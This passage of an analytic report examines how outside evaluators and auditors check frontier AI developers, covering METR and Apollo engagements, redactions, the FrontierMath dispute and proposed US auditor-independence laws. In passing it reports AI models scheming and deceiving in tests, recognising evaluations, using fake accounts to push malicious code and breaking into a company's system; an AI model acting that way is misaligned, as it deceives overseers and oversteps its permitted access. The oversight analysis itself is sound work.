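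A few organisations do much of the work that needs confidential access. METR, a non-profit, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own and reviews developers' claims about risk. Apollo Research looks for signs that a model deceives its users or developer, and SecureBio tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models for their governments.

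### From invitation to publication

An engagement usually begins a few weeks before a release, when a developer asks an organisation it already knows to test a nearly finished model. An evaluator can also ask for access, but the developer can refuse. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its August 2025 report on third-party assessments describes developers bringing in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", but the developer decides which times and depths those are.

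The developer and the evaluator then sign a contract specifying what the evaluator may see, must keep secret and may publish. The developer normally keeps the model on its own servers and gives the evaluator remote access. The model is often an early version, and the developer may keep training it after the tests.

In spring 2025, Apollo tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The model schemed and deceived so readily that Apollo advised Anthropic not to release that version, even to its own staff. Anthropic blamed much of the behaviour on a flaw in training, changed the model, and published Apollo's advice in the system card, the document in which a developer describes its tests of a new model. Apollo's findings concerned the early version, so readers had to rely largely on Anthropic's own tests for evidence that the released model was better.

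Outside evaluators often have little time. After testing OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, METR wrote that it had done the work relatively quickly and with simple tools, and that more effort might have elicited better performance. An evaluator can also decide that it has learned too little to draw conclusions. When Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, the model's output so often included remarks that it was probably in a test that Apollo saw little point in a formal assessment without substantial further experiments.

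Developers usually read a draft of an evaluator's report before the evaluator publishes it. They can reasonably ask to correct mistakes and remove secrets, but some contracts give them more control. METR disclosed that its August 2025 report on GPT-5 needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information for the evaluation. In other cases, the evaluator publishes nothing itself, and the developer summarises the results in its system card.

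### Which developers take part

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies might deliberately cause harm. According to METR, the companies let its staff test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review private evidence about how the companies controlled their agents. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company could then decide which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the public report. METR said the companies had held back nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

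xAI and the Chinese developers were not among the four developers in the pilot. This does not prove that they refuse outside scrutiny, since METR may not have asked them all to take part. But developers do not have to explain why they stayed out, or return for the next round.

Outsiders can evaluate some developers' models without the developer's permission. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, lets anyone download the weights of its main models, and CAISI published an evaluation of several of them in September 2025. Evaluators who have the weights can take as long as they like and publish whatever they find. But they cannot see the company's internal tests or unreleased models, or check whether it keeps its promises.

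Government institutes do not need a developer's money, but they need its cooperation to test an unreleased product. In 2025 CAISI found weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

An institute can also publish findings that embarrass a developer. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, during an AISI test, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code. AISI and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about why newer models had behaved better, which may have been because of better training or because the models detected that they were being tested. Without AISI's own test, the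 public would have heard only one side of that disagreement.

### Where evaluators depend on developers

An evaluator that charges nothing still needs the developer's goodwill to test the next model. METR, for instance, has said it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits.

Evaluators can also have a financial interest in a developer through shares. Many people who understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them have worked for a developer, and some still own shares in it. At Anthropic's valuation of $1.3 trillion, a 0.001 per cent holding is worth $13 million. If a harsh report lowered the share price by 5 per cent, an evaluator with that holding would lose $650,000.

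In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges observes that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a company would normally have to step aside from auditing it, and that many METR staff might fail such a test. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people for the job and objects that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR.

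The social ties, the developers' control over access and the approval clause in the GPT-5 contract are documented, but their effect on evaluators' conclusions is mostly inferred. There appears to be no public case of a frontier developer cutting off an evaluator over a harsh report. This is only mildly reassuring, because the contracts are private and an evaluator that softened its wording to keep its access would have no reason to say so.

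### The FrontierMath dispute

In one case, a contract kept a financial relationship hidden. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, released FrontierMath, a set of new and very difficult mathematics problems that it had commissioned from expert mathematicians. Epoch kept most of the problems private so that models could not learn the answers in training. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of the problems, compared with about 2 per cent for earlier models.

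The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for supporting the work. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems said they had not known this, and critics asked whether OpenAI had used its access to prepare o3 for the test.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, accepted much of the criticism in January 2025. He wrote that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems and supported Epoch's plan to hold some material back as an independent check. Epoch later said that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and would not receive the solutions to 50 of them.

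Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, denied any misuse. He said the company had downloaded the problems long after it finalized o3's training data, and had looked at the results only after choosing which version of the model to announce.

The public version of o3 scored about 10 per cent when Epoch tested it in April 2025. The gap between this score and OpenAI's December result is weak evidence of cheating, because OpenAI had tested a different version with far more computation, and Epoch used a newer set of problems. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems or that Epoch adjusted a score.

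The problem was that OpenAI's interest in FrontierMath was kept secret, so for about six weeks readers took the benchmark for an independent test and could not allow for that interest. A mathematics benchmark is much easier to check than a safety assessment, because every answer is right or wrong and Epoch could run the test again. If a developer secretly paid for a judgement about whether its safeguards were adequate, outsiders would have far less evidence to check it against.

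### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic's risk reports is the best evidence that an invited reviewer can be critical. In these reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, answered questions in writing and made staff available for interviews. Anthropic and METR both revised their documents during the review, and METR agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low.

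A developer that revises its report after hearing the criticism can make the reviewer's objections look baseless. In March, METR (2026) addressed this problem by publishing separate reviews of the February and March drafts of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic let the reviewers read five passages that it removed from the public version and answered more than two dozen of their questions.

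The next review was much harsher. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 risk report that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the danger that AI might greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

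METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed only because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public sign that the model had automated a key field. A compliance auditor might have passed a report like this.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic's case relied heavily on non-public evidence, but METR did not review whether the company was right to withhold it from the public.

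#### The October 2026 review

In its next risk report, a 186-page document published in August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low" (see the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also listed reasons the estimate might be wrong. For example, models might have stronger hidden abilities, or recognise tests more often, than the company believed.

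Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's response on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, a reason that weakens as models improve. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

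The reviewers ran no tests of their own. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples in that version that were missing from the public one led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Under the contract, Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or stopped its publication. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions after the company's comments. Anthropic deserves credit for that, and the review is evidence against the view that evaluators always stay silent in exchange for access. The evidence would be stronger if the company had been unable to suppress the review, because the public never learns about the reports that developers suppress.

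#### The November 2026 assessment

METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal data on training, and time with researchers who could explain them. The access was better than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself.

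Most of the METR staff involved judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. One piece of evidence was an index combining many benchmarks, which had risen at about 1.9 times its earlier rate. Other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR subjectively estimated that AI was responsible for roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up.

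The assessment also gave outsiders a rare chance to compare a developer's public and private wording. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was accelerating its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

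The public statement left out the doubt, though it was not false. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed from current ones. The timing does not show that METR's review caused the announcement.

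Readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important kinds of evidence that it could and could not discuss. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the material was commercially sensitive and might show other laboratories how to go faster.

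McCandlish's reason is plausible, and for people worried about the pace of AI it is also a safety reason. But such redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders cannot tell which purpose decided a particular case. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on private judgement at all while the science is so young. She argues that developers seldom make standardised, verifiable claims, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. If only a few insiders see the evidence, other researchers cannot find the insiders' mistakes or develop better standards.

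#### What an invited critic can tell us

In its reviews, METR found errors, contradicted Anthropic's public emphasis and published the results. This refutes the strongest version of Gyges's argument, that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic at all. Outside scrutiny can also help before the reviewer has written anything. While collecting test transcripts to share with METR in August 2026, Anthropic found a batch that its earlier search had missed, which contained a fourth incident of a Claude model breaking into a real company's system. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million and found no further cases as serious.

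But METR is an unusually favourable case. It does not depend on audit fees, its reputation rests on candour, and the company it was reviewing had publicly promised more outside scrutiny. Suppose eight organisations could review a developer, and the developer invites the two it finds easiest to work with. If both publish criticism, observers learn that those two are honest, but not what the other six would have found or why the developer did not want them. Observers learn even less about a developer that invites nobody.

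METR's main conclusions also gave Anthropic little reason to retaliate. METR agreed each time that the risk of catastrophe was low or very low, though it criticised the reasoning. Nobody has yet seen what happens when a voluntary reviewer tells a developer, days before a valuable release, that the risk is too high.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic changed its terms in October 2026. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's and was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic said that evaluators need independence and should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. It also reported signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

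Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their reports. But it can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The November assessment showed how much a company can withhold through redaction alone, so the lack of a veto matters less than it first seems. The right to tell readers that a redaction was important may matter more, because it helps keep them from mistaking an incomplete report for a complete one.

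When evaluators work inside the company, staff have a harder time hiding problems, and evaluators can follow up on casual remarks that would never appear in a document. But they also socialize with the people they are judging, which could bias them. The arrangement is also voluntary for Anthropic, and a company under commercial pressure could end it or quietly make it less useful. Evaluators could then protest publicly, but they could not force the company to let them back in.

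### Voluntary standards

Developers and evaluators have each tried to write down how outside assessments should be done. An August 2025 report from the Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, describes three purposes for an assessment. An assessor can confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning. The assessor can also test the model with different methods to check the developer's conclusions, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks.

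These three kinds of assessment give very different protection. A team that repeated Larkfield's pathogen test would only confirm the score. A team that reviewed the method might notice how narrow the questions were, but only a team that used its own method would discover how much the model could help an amateur. Larkfield could truthfully describe any of the three as a third-party assessment.

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a reviewer who only reads documents learns how the developer meant its safeguards to work, which may differ from how they behave under stress. This limit applies to METR's October review, which relied only on Anthropic's report. The Forum says outside assessments complement a developer's internal checks but do not replace them, and its report does not cover auditing or compliance with regulation. The Forum values independence mainly because outsiders can bring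 new methods and unbiased judgement.

The evaluators treated independence as a question of contract terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and the non-profit Transluce, produced AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in third-party evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum leaves the depth and timing of an assessment to the developer, whereas evaluators that follow AEF-1 expect certain conditions to be met before they present their work as independent. Readers can then ask whether a report met the standard, which is easier than guessing the terms of a contract they cannot see.

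AEF-1 could also help evaluators negotiate. If all the leading evaluators insist on the same terms, a developer gains nothing by shopping among them. But neither document is binding, and a developer that finds AEF-1 too demanding can hire a firm outside the coalition or publish only its own tests. Evaluators can enforce their standard only while developers need them, so a law that accepted a report from any auditor would weaken the evaluators' position.

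## Rules on the auditor's independence and competence

A law can let a developer choose its auditor but restrict the choice by excluding auditors with certain ties, setting the terms of the contract or requiring a licence. Gujarat's pollution auditors worked under several such rules and still reported false readings.

American lawmakers have adopted or proposed several combinations of these rules. For example, the New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), a pending bill, would have large developers hire a "third party verifier" each year to check whether they comply with their own frameworks.

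| Rule | Illinois SB 315 and FRONTIER Act, large developers | FRONTIER Act, very large developers | California AB 1405 | New York A. 11636 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to audit | None needed | Federal licence | State registration | None until 2029, then state accreditation |
| Financial interests | Ban in both directions | Independence from the AI industry | Ban if likely to impair independence | Ban in both directions until 2029 |
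| Fees that depend on the result | Ban | Left to regulations | No express ban | Ban |
| Auditing one's own work | No express rule | Left to regulations | Ban | Left to regulations |
| Staff who change sides | Disclosure of conflicts | Left to regulations | 12-month gap before an audit, no job-seeking during it | State may require a gap afterwards |

### Financial interests and fees

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, has almost the same bans on financial interests and result-dependent fees for large developers as Illinois's SB 315. These bans block the crudest ways of buying a favorable report, such as a bonus for a clean opinion. They don't stop a developer from shopping for a lenient auditor, or an auditor from being lenient in the hope of being rehired the next year.

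Neither text defines "financial interest", and both apply the ban to the audit firm without mentioning its staff. An employee with $13 million of shares in the developer might therefore still work on the audit, although the report would have to disclose the conflict. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the developer, and would require other team members only to disclose theirs. A complete ban could leave too few qualified people, because experts who have left a private company may not be able to sell their shares quickly.

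The bans also don't cover shares in the developer's rivals. An auditor that owned part of Tarn could audit Larkfield, and would profit from a report harsh enough to drive away Larkfield's customers. For very large developers, the FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by requiring an IVO to show independence from the AI industry as a whole. The Under Secretary would have to decide what counts as independence. IVOs would report their sources of funding and check their own staff and leaders for conflicts, but most of their income might come from the developers they assess. A literal reading of the requirement could exclude nearly every specialist.

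The express ban on financial stakes in New York's bill applies only until January 2029. After that, accreditation would depend on the verifier's "ability to address" conflicts of interest, and the state would have to write the ban into its regulations to keep it.

### Consulting, job offers and large clients

An auditor that owns no shares in a developer may still earn far more from advising it than from auditing it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) calls combining these roles a serious conflict of interest. Illinois does not expressly prohibit it, and a court might not treat a consulting contract as a financial interest.

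California's AB 1405 goes further by barring auditors from evaluating a system or control that they materially helped to design, build or operate, according to the final text in CalMatters. A firm that had built Larkfield's filter could not certify it. An auditor could probably still sell Larkfield tax advice, however, and could lose that business if it displeased Larkfield. The law also has a general ban on relationships that could reasonably be expected to impair independence, but someone would have to show that a particular contract was large enough to fall under it.

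Jobs can create similar pressure. A person who has just left a developer may want to protect former colleagues, and one who hopes to work there may not want to offend anyone. AB 1405 bars an auditor from assigning anyone to an audit who worked for the developer in the previous 12 months in a role with material responsibility for the matters under review. It also bars people working on an audit from seeking or accepting a job with the developer during that work. They can accept one the day after the audit ends, because legislators dropped a clause that would have made them wait 12 months.

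Long waiting periods would keep needed experts out of audits in a field that has so few. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees work as subcontractors with a narrow technical task. For example, a biologist who had left Larkfield could explain how its pathogen test works, but somebody else would decide whether the test was good enough. A lead auditor might still act as a front for a subcontractor who did the real work. Requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings discourages this, and Brundage and colleagues cite research that found signatures improved financial audits. Illinois and both parts of the FRONTIER Act require such a signature.

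None of these laws or bills sets a numerical limit on the share of an auditor's income that may come from one client. In other fields, according to Brundage and colleagues, the usual benchmark is 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. If all its clients paid the same fees, a firm would need at least ten clients to meet the lower limit and seven to meet the higher one. In the earlier example, fear of ruin outweighed the wish to keep a client once an auditor had more than five clients, so either limit would be strict enough.

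However, there may not be seven frontier developers willing to hire the same specialist. Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other work. Other work would strengthen an auditor's independence only if the auditor could also lose that work for conducting a lenient AI audit. Customers who buy routine security tests might not care whether the auditor's AI audits are lenient.

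### Disclosing conflicts and changes of auditor

Disclosure helps readers discount a biased report, which they could not do with FrontierMath, but it does not remove the bias. Brundage and colleagues propose public registers of auditors' affiliations and shareholdings, which would help an insurer decide what to charge a developer.

A notice that a developer has replaced its auditor could expose auditor shopping, but neither Illinois nor the FRONTIER Act requires the developer to announce or explain a change. Outsiders might spot a change by comparing two years' published reports, but they wouldn't learn whether the old auditor had been about to object.

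Requiring developers to give notice when they change auditors is probably a weak deterrent on its own, since Lennox found opinion shopping among American companies that had to give such notice. AI laws could also require the outgoing auditor to send the regulator its own account of any disagreement, and the developer to list every firm that had given it a trial assessment.

### Rotation

Mandatory rotation forces a company to change auditors after a fixed number of years. It limits how much future business an auditor can lose by writing a harsh report. Larkfield's auditor stood to lose fees worth $18 million when it could expect to stay indefinitely. With a limit of three years, the fees still to come after its first report are worth only

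$2 million × (0.9 + 0.9²) = $3.42 million

In its third year, the auditor has no more fees from Larkfield to protect. But Tarn will also need a new auditor soon and can read the public reports on Larkfield, so the auditor may still benefit from a reputation for leniency.

Italy has required companies to change audit firms periodically since 1975. Audit firms there served three-year terms that could be renewed twice. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, expected auditors to be strictest in the last term, when they could not be reappointed. They found that audited accounts became more conservative in that term. This fits the idea that the hope of reappointment makes auditors lenient, but by then the auditors also knew their clients better, which may also explain the change.

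Another study of Italy suggests that losing that knowledge makes audits worse. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) found that audited earnings were of lower quality in the first three years after a company changed audit firms than in later years. New auditors worked 17 per cent more hours than normal in their first year but charged 16 per cent less, then more than made up the discount by raising their fees. Departing auditors charged 7 per cent more than normal in their final year. The study concluded that the Italian evidence did not support mandatory rotation.

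According to *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule*, American regulators require rotation of the partner in charge but rejected rotation of the firm, while European regulators require both. *Empirical evidence*, a summary of the same research, notes that rotation brings in a fresh perspective more often but gives auditors less reason to put effort into learning about a client they will soon leave.

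Rotating auditors frequently looks unattractive for frontier AI at present. An auditor needs time to learn how a developer tests its models and who actually makes the decisions, and there may be only two or three competent replacements. If they were busy, the developer would have to turn to a weaker firm. A single term of perhaps five years, which the developer could neither cancel nor renew, would give the auditor time to learn and no need to please the developer to keep the contract. But the developer would still choose the auditor, and could choose a lenient one.

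### Competence and registration

Illinois requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The FRONTIER Act requires the same for audits of large developers. Nobody approves the auditor in advance, so the developer is the first to judge whether the auditor it chose is competent. The rule excludes firms that know nothing about AI, but probably not firms with weak methods, which could hire an expert as easily as firms with strong methods.

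California's registry will make auditors easier to identify, but it won't test their skill before they begin work. An applicant supplies its contact details, any certifications, and a description of its services and procedures. The state's website must say that registration is not an endorsement. AB 1405 requires each audit team to have the necessary knowledge. Anyone can report misconduct, and the law protects an auditor's employees from retaliation if they do. Before removing an auditor from the registry, the state must give it a chance to fix the problem.

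A licensed California accounting firm satisfies AB 1405's independence rules if it follows its profession's own standards, which are stricter than the bill's in some ways. The state's accountancy board investigates complaints against the firm. But the board's experience is with accounting, and a complaint about an AI audit might require it to judge whether the auditor had tested a model properly.

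Even a simple registry costs money. When AB 1405 was at an earlier stage, the California Senate's appropriations committee reported that the responsible agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year. If 100 auditors registered and their fees had to cover $5 million a year, each would pay $50,000 a year, which could deter small specialists.

SB 813 offers auditors a more demanding status, that of independent verification organization (IVO). According to the text on GovBuddy, an IVO must show expertise and submit its proposed methods. A developer it assesses can pay it market rates, but the IVO's operations and management must be independent of that developer. California can suspend or end the designation for conflicts of interest, poor records or lapses in cybersecurity. Developers can still use other auditors, but Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO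 Dive that California's laws were a "first step" towards a system with more required audits.

New York would phase in a stricter rule. Developers could choose any verifier without a financial stake until January 2029, and only accredited ones after that. To be accredited, verifiers would need expertise in both corporate compliance and model safety. The delay gives auditors time to gain experience, but developers could get used to lenient firms during that time and then lobby to have those firms accredited.

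AI companies and their critics disagree about whether auditors should need a government licence. In a June 2026 comparison of proposals, Fathom called OpenAI's the weakest on this point because developers would hire their own auditors, who would not need a licence. Anthropic's proposal included licensing. Fathom promotes independent verification organisations (IVOs), so it could be expected to prefer licences, but it also thinks a competitive marketplace suits voluntary verification better than mandatory verification.

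### How an auditor could lose its licence

The FRONTIER Act sets the strictest entry test for auditors. An applicant must submit a plan that covers its methods, its staff's qualifications and the names of any subcontractors. The Under Secretary may grant a licence only after finding that the plan is adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assesses have acceptable safeguards. Subcontractors must meet the same rules on conflicts of interest and qualifications as the applicant.

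The bill also makes leniency risky after the licence is granted. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models that the IVO verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards. The IVO can keep its licence only by showing that it reported the failure and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the safeguards failed because the developer didn't carry out the remedy.

Suppose an IVO reports that Larkfield's pathogen test is too narrow and recommends the filter. If Larkfield refuses and the safeguards prove inadequate, the IVO keeps its licence. It would lose the licence if it had approved the model, given only a vague warning, or recommended only a few extra test questions, which would not have been enough to fix the problem.

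This changes the auditor's incentives because an auditor that loses its licence loses every client that needs an IVO. The chance of exposure also rises, since the Under Secretary can act on evidence of poor safeguards without waiting for a catastrophe. Suppose an IVO has three equal clients and a 50 per cent chance of losing one after a harsh report. By the earlier condition, it has a financial reason to be honest if the chance of exposure is above one in six.

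#### Could it make auditors too cautious?

The bill penalises an IVO for passing an unsafe model, even by honest mistake, but not for rejecting a safe one. An IVO may therefore raise an objection just to protect itself.

Let *s* be the chance, in the IVO's judgement, that the safeguards are inadequate. Approving them carries an expected cost of *sqL*, where *q* is the chance of exposure if they are inadequate and *L* is the value of the licence. Objecting has an expected cost of *pV*, from the possible loss of the client. The IVO is financially better off objecting when

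*s* > *pV* ÷ *qL*

With three equal clients, *L* is 3*V*. Suppose the chance of exposure is 50 per cent. If the IVO also has a 50 per cent chance of losing the client when it objects, it objects only when it thinks the chance of inadequate safeguards is above one in three. If its rivals are fully booked, so that the chance of losing the client is only 5 per cent, it objects when it thinks the chance of inadequate safeguards is above one in 30.

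The same clause can thus leave auditors too lenient in a competitive market and make them very cautious in a market with few auditors. Caution over a one-in-30 risk is sensible when the remedy is a cheap filter, but excessive when it means withholding a useful medical model for months. Like the threat of lawsuits, the clause gives IVOs a reason to turn down the riskiest developers.

The Under Secretary may also hesitate to revoke an IVO's licence if no other IVO could take over its clients. That hesitation would weaken the deterrent by making punishment less likely. A fine or short suspension would be easier to impose, but the bill sets no fines for IVOs.

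Victims of a catastrophe could rarely sue a lenient IVO, so lawsuits would add little pressure to be strict. The FRONTIER Act makes a licensed IVO immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, unless the claimant proves by "clear and convincing evidence" that the IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Brundage and colleagues wanted narrower protection that depended on following best practice. The immunity doesn't appear to cover a developer's claim that an unfair report hurt its sales, so a developer might still sue a strict IVO.

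### Inspecting the auditors

A licence deters leniency only if someone checks the auditor's work. American accounting firms used to review one another. In 2002, after Enron collapsed, Congress replaced these reviews with a new regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). A firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a public company. The PCAOB inspects a selection of the firm's audits and can fine the firm or bar it from auditing public companies.

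Public companies still pay for their own audits, so the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) offers evidence on how far oversight can make up for that arrangement. It inspects audit firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and firms with fewer every three years. It publishes a report on each firm but doesn't reveal which companies' audits it examined.

Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, tested whether investors trusted company accounts more once inspections began. The more investors trust a company's figures, the more its share price should move when profits are unexpectedly high or low. The inspections reached different audit firms at different times, so the economists could compare price reactions before and after each firm's inspection. For the largest audit firms, they used foreign companies listed in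 the United States as a comparison, because the first inspections did not cover those companies' auditors.

Share prices reacted significantly more strongly to unexpected profits after inspections of auditors began. The effect came mainly from profitable companies, and also appeared among clients of small auditors, whose first inspections took place over three years. It was even stronger among companies exempt from another major reform, which required outside checks of internal controls, so that reform was probably not the cause.

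This is good evidence that inspections increased trust, but weaker evidence that audits became more accurate. Gipper and colleagues did not weigh the benefits against the costs. One of them was a PCAOB research fellow, and another was an economic adviser to the PCAOB.

Researchers have also compared foreign auditors that the PCAOB can inspect with those whose governments keep its inspectors out. The auditors it can inspect issued more going-concern warnings, reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls and allowed less earnings manipulation. The two groups had looked similar before inspections began.

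But more warnings don't always mean better audits. Aobdia's *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality* compared common measures with the PCAOB's inspection findings and found that audits with going-concern warnings were more likely to have deficiencies. Some auditors may issue a warning to protect themselves instead of doing the work properly. An IVO that could save its licence by raising an objection might do the same, so the number of objections would be a poor measure of its quality.

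The PCAOB's inspection reports are more informative about some audit firms than others. *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality*, by Zhang and Gunny, found that among firms inspected every three years, clients of those whose reports listed serious deficiencies were more likely to have to correct their accounts later. Among the larger firms, which are inspected annually, the results conflicted and the reports did not reliably separate good auditors from bad ones.

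Opinion shopping was still common among distressed companies after the PCAOB began its work. Inspection seems to have improved the general standard of audits while leaving clients free to look for the most favourable auditor who met that standard.

### A similar body for AI

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would be a private non-profit that could pay staff more than the government does and change its methods quickly, but the government would have the final say on its standards. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work, withdraw accreditation, and fine serious offenders or refer them for enforcement. It could inspect an audit by having another auditor repeat it with the same access.

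The FRONTIER Act would give much of this work to the Under Secretary. The power to order extra assessments could serve as a form of inspection, but the bill does not require a different IVO to carry them out, and the same IVO would probably repeat its mistakes. California came closer to creating a separate body. In July 2026, the California Assembly's privacy committee considered a version of SB 813 that included an AI Standards and Safety Commission, but the final law gave the work to an existing agency.

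An oversight board would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts as the developers, so industry could gain control of it without bribing anyone. If most of the board's technical advisers came from developers, they might sincerely believe that the industry's usual tests are sufficient and that a stricter auditor's methods are unreasonable. This is hard to avoid. SB 813, for example, requires California to consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts.

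To limit capture, Brundage and colleagues recommend several sources of funding, clear conflict-of-interest rules and a substantial share of board members from outside the AI and auditing industries. They would also let several governments appoint and remove board members, so that no single government could control the body. That might be hard to combine with enforcement, since Congress may not want officials chosen by foreign governments to decide who can audit American companies.

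Critics have called the PCAOB slow, secretive and weak, even though it has thousands of audits it can inspect and plenty of former accountants to hire. An overseer of AI auditors might inspect fewer than ten developers' audits a year, and its staff would know most of the people involved. It could still remove incompetent auditors and catch some dishonest ones. But unless it also controlled appointments, each developer could keep choosing the most lenient auditor that had passed inspection.

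## Taking the choice of auditor away from the developer

None of the AI laws and bills described so far assigns an auditor to a developer. Illinois, the FRONTIER Act, New York's pending bill and the European code of practice all leave the choice to the company. In *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, Schwab (2026) proposes letting New York's developers choose freely only for about 18 months, while the state sets up accreditation. She leaves open who would match assessors with developers after that.

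Regulators seldom appoint private auditors in other industries either. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compared ten American third-party audit regimes, in areas ranging from children's toys to nursing homes. In the six that used private auditors, the audited company chose and paid them. In the other four, the regulator chose the auditors, which were public bodies. Raji and colleagues still recommend that a regulator or accreditation body choose AI auditors, or that a central fund pay them. They rely partly on the Gujarat trial, which made both changes together. Brundage and colleagues want research into alternatives to having the audited company pay, but recommend none yet because there is little evidence on how well they work.

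The main designs, in their simplest form, are:

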